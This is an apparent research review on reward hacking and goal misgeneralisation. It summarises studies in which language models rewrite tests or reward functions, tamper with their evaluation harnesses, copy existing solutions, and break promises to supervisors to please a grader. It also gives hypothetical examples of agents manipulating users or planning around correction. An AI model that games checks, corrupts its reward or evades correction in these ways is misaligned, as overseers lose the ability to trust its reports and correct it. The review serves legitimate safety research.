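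*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes only one remaining way to fail, in which a solution passes the tests without being correct. This category is broad because tests try a program on only some inputs. A program that gives wrong results on 5 per cent of inputs has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests and a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned partial credit for output that built but did not pass the formal verifier. The model quickly learned to raise its reward, but according to the paper, this doesn't show that it got better at verification.

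Many tasks also have no simple check. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked at all, and even in mathematics, a fixed rule may reject a correct answer because the same object can be written in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared fixed rules with language models as checkers and found that a strong language model mattered most when answers were hard to verify. But a language model that checks answers is again a judge whose errors a policy may learn to exploit.

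### Rewards grounded in experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose using real outcomes as rewards far more widely. They contrast grounded rewards, which come from an action's consequences, with human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates the action before anyone sees those consequences. People can also supply grounded rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake gives better evidence of its quality than an expert who has only read the recipe.

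"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mainly argues that rewarding an agent based on people's ratings of its actions, made before the consequences are seen, limits what it can learn, because it can't discover strategies that the raters underrate. The paper points to AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

One signal rarely captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could select and combine several. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's feedback would then adjust the network. The agent would optimise the grounded signals, while the system as a whole optimised the user's satisfaction.

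Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward function this way by trial and error. For example, an agent told to make paperclips would cause concern, and its reward would change, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that the approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and increases some safety risks.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but argues that the "Era of Experience" proposal doesn't supply a safe reward function. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a machine that shakes it, which would be input tampering. It could also force the user to exercise, and then the measurement would be accurate but the reward function would be at fault. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe or threaten the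 examiner.

According to Byrnes, feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent can also gain by forcing or manipulating people into giving good feedback. Choosing carefully among combinations of signals doesn't help either if every combination rewards something dangerous.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. Developers notice a fault, switch the agent off and change the reward. The method fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, as the gridworld agent does when it walks around the user tile. Silver and Sutton's agent might do this too, depending on how it plans for changes in its reward, which they don't specify. They suggest that it could use a model of the world to predict both its rewards and its conversations with the user. If those predictions include the effect of feedback on the reward function, the agent can gain by steering that function towards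 something easy to satisfy.

Byrnes argues from examples, which can't prove that every such reward function is dangerous. Byrnes thinks that a safe one probably exists, since human brains learn from rewards and many people are kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes part of the difficulty to reward functions being written in code rather than natural language.

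Silver and Sutton's approach also conflicts with MONA, in which an overseer scores each action by how promising it looks, a form of prejudgement. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, whereas the MONA researchers treat them as a danger. Confining an agent to plans its overseer understands makes it safer partly because it can't find the better plans that Silver and Sutton want.

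### Models that can edit their tests

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function in a task they had not trained on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened less than 1 per cent of the time, but that neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

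In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that used coding environments from its actual model training. According to Thaman's summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model that learned to game its rewards in these environments could go on to misbehave more broadly in some evaluations, for example by pretending to be aligned or attempting sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects.

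Wu and Tang followed the process from the first training step. They gave two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the ability to change the tests that scored their programs, but never suggested that they do so. The same pattern appeared with both models and in all five repetitions:

- In about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but usually in ways that their own programs still failed.
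- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, now in ways that always passed, and this came to dominate.

Wu and Tang then varied how much reward honest work could bring. When the problems were easier, the larger model kept solving them honestly, but the smaller one, which solved fewer, still went back to tampering. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, tampering returned sooner, and tighter limits brought it back sooner still. This is good evidence that a lack of reward from honest work causes the return to tampering, because the researchers controlled that reward directly.

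They also found a direction in the models' internal activity that was associated with taking shortcuts, and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. This suppressed tampering more reliably than altering the models' activity while they wrote. Ordinary training, with or without access to the tests, hardly changed the direction, so it remained usable as a detector. That comparison didn't include models trained against the detector, in which the direction is most likely to change. They acknowledge that denying access to the tests is generally simpler.

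### Safety gridworlds for language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted nine small gridworlds from 2017 so that language models could play them as text. Some have a hidden reward, the intended one, as well as the observed reward. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. In another, the agent should never take a certain shortcut but is penalised for it only when a supervisor is present.

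The researchers told the models the available actions but not the goal. The table shows average rewards before any training on the games.

| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Tomatoes | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomatoes | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |

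The gap in the tomato game is consistent with input tampering, but it is weak evidence about motives, since a model that hasn't identified its task may use the bucket without any intent to cheat. Good scores can also be misleading. One model scored very well in a game that tests whether an agent resists interruption, but only because it wrongly treated the interruption tile as something to collect.

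In a boat-racing game, an agent earns reward for crossing arrows but is supposed to complete laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, so its failure was partly due to missing instructions. But the version of Qwen3 trained to reason scored 48 without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. Before training, these models did badly on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two. During training on the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. They found this trick so quickly that they never tried a full lap. In the absent-supervisor game, the models settled on the shortcut. Encouraging them to explore only delayed this, and scoring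 individual steps didn't prevent it.

This training shows that optimising a badly chosen reward can widen the gap. But it didn't include the tomato game, so it doesn't show that such optimisation teaches these models to corrupt their observations.

### Frontier models on realistic tasks

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. Every task could be solved honestly, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. The models could also take shortcuts, such as copying answers from the grader's files, inventing intermediate results or changing the code that measured their performance. A program outside the models' reach worked out the correct results and graded their work, so the benchmark could record an exploit without letting it distort the grade.

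The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The share was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but afterwards learned mostly from examples. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

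Simple precautions, such as removing access to the grader's files, lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Task difficulty affects more recent models in the same way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, and nearly every model looked for the existing solution when its own attempts stalled. Such searches were rare on easy problems. None of the searches on the hard tasks could succeed, because Gui had removed the solutions and blocked internet access.

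Searching for an existing solution to copy is not reward tampering in the strict sense, because the tests would have worked as intended and the copied solution would have fixed the program. The reward would still have been wrong for training, because it was meant to teach the model to work out solutions itself. Protecting the tests doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

### Agents that rewrite their own evaluation

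A language-model agent runs inside a program, often called a harness, that gives it tools, manages its memory and may also score its work. Some agents improve themselves by editing this harness, testing each new version and keeping the ones that score well. If the agent can also edit the scoring code, a version can be kept because it inflates its own score, much as H59 did in Eurisko.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to look for such edits in the published records of four self-improving systems and one automated research system, ScientistOne.

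| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concerned the evaluation code. The final best agents still had an average of 5.2 findings from earlier versions in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

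These rates are probably less alarming than they look. Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on edits they had planted, and it found 74.9 per cent of the bad ones but also flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one edit in 48 per cent of iterations containing ten harmless edits. The planted harmless edits closely resembled the bad ones, so the auditor may wrongly flag fewer edits in ordinary code. The definition of tampering is also broad. It covers violations such as incomplete records, even if the edit didn't raise the score or the agent didn't intend it to, so ordinary bugs can count.

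The findings are still a concern because they persist in the code that each later version inherits. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have needed a proof that a change was useful, whereas these systems rely on measured performance, which the change itself may have distorted.

### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead people to lose control of AI. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the subject adequately and was likely to apply outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability but means that the evidence points towards the behaviour and has significant weaknesses.

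That rating rests on two studies, one by Denison and colleagues and a 2025 study of reasoning models that gamed their instructions. The main doubt was whether models would behave this way without special training or suggestive prompts. Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025. Thaman's and Gui's results partly resolve the doubt, since neither study trained or prompted the models to cheat. Both still used artificial environments, and Gui reports that some models recognised they were in a test.

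The percentages from these studies don't form a trend because Thaman counted runs with an exploit, Wang and colleagues counted iterations with a suspicious edit, and Denison and colleagues counted rewritten reward functions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such rates. It recommends that researchers state what they counted, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they identified an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

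### What it costs to fake an outcome

Checkers and measured outcomes differ greatly in how easily an agent can fake them.

| Source of reward | An easy way to fake it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can edit | Change the tests | Store and run them outside the agent's reach |
| Hidden tests | Write a program that works only in common cases | Use more tests, and more varied ones |
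| A simulator | Exploit an error in the simulation | Confirm the result with physical trials |
| A sensor | Interfere with the sensor | Use several independent sensors |
| A user's report | Mislead or pressure the user | Check it against evidence the agent can't influence |
| A formal proof | Prove an easier statement | Have people fix the statement in advance |

The difficulty of faking a result affects agents in different ways. An agent that plans ahead weighs that difficulty against the reward it would gain. In training, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, whether a model learns to fake results depends on how often it happens to produce a successful fake. Wu and Tang's models could edit the tests from the start, so they had many chances to find a fake that worked.

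Proofs are unusually hard to fake. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The kernel, the part of the checker that has to be correct, is small enough for experts to examine closely. A false result would require an error in the kernel or an unjustified assumption, and people can inspect the list of assumptions. Unlike a set of tests, a proof that a program is correct covers every input the proved statement describes.

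A proof checker removes human error from judging the proof, but not from deciding what to prove. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can earn its reward by proving something trivial. Even if people write the statement, it may not express what they meant. For example, "The program returns a sorted list" is true of a program that always returns an empty list.

The checker's verdict must also reach the training system without being altered, because a reward is only as hard to fake as the weakest part of the process that produces it. If the verdict passes through a file that the agent can edit, the agent can forge the file more easily than it can find an error in the proof checker's kernel, so a stronger checker would not make the reward harder to fake.

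Designers can recheck a proof later, or run a program against new tests, on a machine the agent has never had access to. They can't remeasure a user's heart rate from last Tuesday, so a reward based on it depends on the sensor having been accurate at the time.

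## Whether training gives an agent the goal it is rewarded for

The proofs behind both defences describe an agent that contains a function, calculates the function's value for every plan and takes the plan with the highest value. Most of today's AI systems don't work like this. Developers reward a neural network during training, and the rewards change its weights. The proofs don't establish whether the finished network will pursue the reward, the task or something else.

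### What one update does

Suppose a cleaning robot sees a piece of litter and can either pick it up or walk past. A single weight θ sets the probability that it picks the litter up:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. The robot picks up the litter and its designers give it a reward r of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm, the type used to train most language models, then changes the weight:

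θ ← θ + α × r × (1 − p).

α sets the step size, and 1 − p is the gradient of log p. If α is 1, θ rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62.

The reward appears only in the rule that changes the weight. The robot doesn't have to observe the reward, predict it or represent it. If the designers delete the reward function after training, the robot will act exactly as before. An ideal reward maximiser couldn't act as before, because it compares plans by the reward it predicts for them.

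The forum post *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between learning from reward and choosing actions. After training stops, the agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from reward. An agent that never stops learning, like a person, does both at once.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Training can produce the wrong goal even if nothing corrupts the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which an agent playing a video game earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

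The reward function was correct, and the agent didn't tamper with it. But during training, the goals "go right" and "go to the coin" led to the same actions and rewards, and therefore the same updates. An agent that has learned to go right will run past a coin in the middle of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

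An agent trained with a utility bound to the real world may still learn a different goal. Suppose designers write a reward function that counts real diamonds and ignores fakes. If they use it only to train a network, and every shiny object in training is a diamond, the network may learn to collect shiny objects. Training with fakes would separate those two goals, but the designers would also have to think of every other feature that always accompanies a diamond.

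Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation in general-purpose AI "weakly plausible", the same rating they gave reward hacking. They found few studies, mostly in narrow experimental settings.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not optimise reward. According to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner thinks the view that they do needs premises that rarely hold.

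The argument starts from the update rule, under which reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. In the cleaning robot, that computation was probably about litter. Suppose the robot later discovers the button that its designers press to reward it. It may understand that pressing the button would produce reward, but training has strengthened its decisions about litter, not decisions about reward. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then pick up less litter. A realistic agent has the same reason to refuse a change to its utility function.

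Some textbook theorems prove that a learning algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't settle the question either, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with high reward, such as running to the right.

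If Turner is correct, trained agents will tamper less often than ideal reward maximisers would. Denison and colleagues' models rarely rewrote their reward function, which is consistent with this. But the argument also counts against the two defences, since training an agent on a well-designed reward function would not guarantee that it learns the matching goal.

Turner has since withdrawn the original argument's assumption that an agent would not have learned about reward early in training, when its goals take shape. A language model is trained on a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that reliably chooses getting reward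 without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

### Why training might favour reward-seekers

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) asks which motives would cause training to strengthen them. Three kinds of model could earn the maximum reward:

- a model that wants reward, or something closely tied to it
- a "schemer", which wants some later outcome and earns reward in order to keep its influence until then
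- a model with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour

The motive the developers intended may do worse than any of these. If some of a program's tests are wrong, a model that wants to write correct programs will fail those tests, while a reward-seeker will pass them.

Training doesn't favour every kind of tampering. Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it edits the file but the training algorithm uses a separate copy of the rewards, the edit doesn't increase its reward, so training won't strengthen that goal. If it can't edit the file, it can raise the number only by earning real reward, so training will strengthen the goal.

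A patchwork might seem the most likely result, since each narrow motive is easy to learn. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simple model to show why varied training could favour reward-seeking instead. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward, a fraction p, and the rest:

average reward = p × (average with such reasoning) + (1 − p) × (average without it).

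To see how this works, suppose that the model reasons about reward in 1 per cent of its attempts, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the others. Suppose also that one weight controls p and another controls ordinary skill at the task, each in the same way as θ controls the robot. The gradients are

reward-seeking: 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.004

ordinary skill: 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.16.

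With a single task, ordinary skill improves so much faster that it removes the advantage of reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common. But if there are 100 such tasks, and reward-seeking carries over between them while ordinary skills don't, the gradients for reward-seeking add up to 0.4, 2.5 times the gradient for skill at any one task.

The result depends heavily on which skills transfer between tasks. Ordinary skills such as arithmetic are also useful in many tasks, and the more widely they transfer, the smaller the advantage of reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* calls its own assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models.

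Researchers may be unable to tell which motive a model has from its rewards in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later. It adds that the selection model leaves out an important influence, the conclusions an AI might reach by reflecting on its own motives.

### Models that think about the grader

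OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the written reasoning of its model o3 during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, even when the task mentioned neither. This happened in tests of both capability and alignment. In one test, such reasoning became steadily more common while the total length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

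Such reasoning doesn't show what the model's goal is. The model may be pursuing a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, or it may just be working out what the task requires. In one test, later training reduced the share of answers with this reasoning from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and bad behaviour fell too. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model's reasons for behaving well had changed or whether it had stopped writing them down.

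Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so they give the copies no behaviour to imitate.

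Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader even against what it believed the leadership wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and even an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

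They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat by editing tests. On one question of style, changing the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating version had apparently learned to please graders more generally. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

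This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. However, the trend comes from a single training run, and the method assumes that the documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly, so that it includes pleasing the grader for some further purpose. Their tests did not offer the kind of choice between reward and the task that Turner describes, and breaking a promise to satisfy a grader is different from tampering with the grader.

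Anthropic's researchers looked for similar reasoning inside a model using a tool that translates its internal activity into text. They checked the results with probes because the text is sometimes made up. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, awareness of a grader increased during training in some coding environments, and the model rarely mentioned it in writing. Most of it was a passive belief that someone would grade the work. When the researchers suppressed this awareness, the model received less reward, but the changes they saw were mainly in style, such as drawing less attention to its own good conduct. They studied a different version from the one Anthropic released, and its training may have gone differently.

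Some bad behaviour may also be habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, another forum post, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A model that pursued a user's approval would stop exaggerating its success once the user made clear that they disliked it, but the post describes models that agree to stop and then keep exaggerating. The post acknowledges that models also adapt to what they think a grader wants, so a system can contain both reflexes and reward-pursuit. The two need different remedies, because better information about what people want can redirect a reward-seeker but may have no effect on a reflex.

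### When a part corrupts the signal

Even if an agent as a whole has the right utility function, one of its parts may not. Armstrong's *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes an agent made of five modules. One interprets evidence, one suggests plans, one predicts their results, one (V) rates the predictions and one (D) makes the final decision. V scores states of the world, so the agent as a whole seems safe from wireheading. But if D has learned to get high ratings from V and becomes very good at it, D may choose actions that corrupt V.

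Suppose D can choose an honest plan that V will rate at 0.8 on each of ten steps, or a plan that V rates at 0.5 now but that rewires V to output 1 on the other nine steps. D prefers the second plan, which scores 9.5 against 8, if training rewarded it for the total of V's ratings, but it chooses the honest plan if training rewarded it only for choosing the plan that V rates highest now.

A reader of the post raised this point, asking why anyone would train D on future ratings. The same reader doubted that the other modules would try to gain resources, since their job is only to solve the immediate problem. These objections narrow Armstrong's worry but don't remove it, because a module trained only on its immediate job may still learn a different goal, as the coin experiment shows.

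### Planners as test cases

The proofs apply best to systems that use the reward function when they choose an action. Gwern, a writer on AI, argues, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is plainly right for an algorithm that plans by searching for high predicted reward. The table arranges some common designs by how closely they fit the proofs.

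| Design | Where the reward function is used | What the proofs can tell us |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network acting alone | Only in training | Little, because the network may have learned another goal |
| A network whose answers a reward model ranks | In training and in picking the final answer | The ranking step favours errors in the score, but only among the answers the network offers |
| A search guided by learned estimates of value | Mainly in training the estimates | It depends on how well the estimates match the reward |
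| A search through a learned world model, scored by an explicit reward function | In every comparison of plans | Most, if the world model is accurate and the search is thorough |

The assistant that built houses in Minecraft has some features of the last design, but errors in its neural networks' predictions could mislead its search.

An explicit planner also brings back the dangers that Turner considers unlikely in trained networks. If its reward function reads a sensor, the planner can decide to forge the reading the first time its world model predicts that this will work, even if it has never tried forgery or been rewarded for it.

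Planners are good test cases because researchers can set and inspect their goals directly. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, researchers could build two planners with the same world model, one that counts the diamonds in its view and one that counts those it believes are in the goal area. The theory predicts that only the first will collect fakes for their own sake. If the second also does, the researchers can look for the fault in the world model, the search or the function that reads the beliefs. With a language model, Højmark and colleagues had to retrain two copies for each comparison and still couldn't inspect the goal directly.

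Developers might later train a network to imitate the planner and so avoid a slow search. A successful test would not cover that network, because it would not compare plans by the explicit function and could learn to run to the right.
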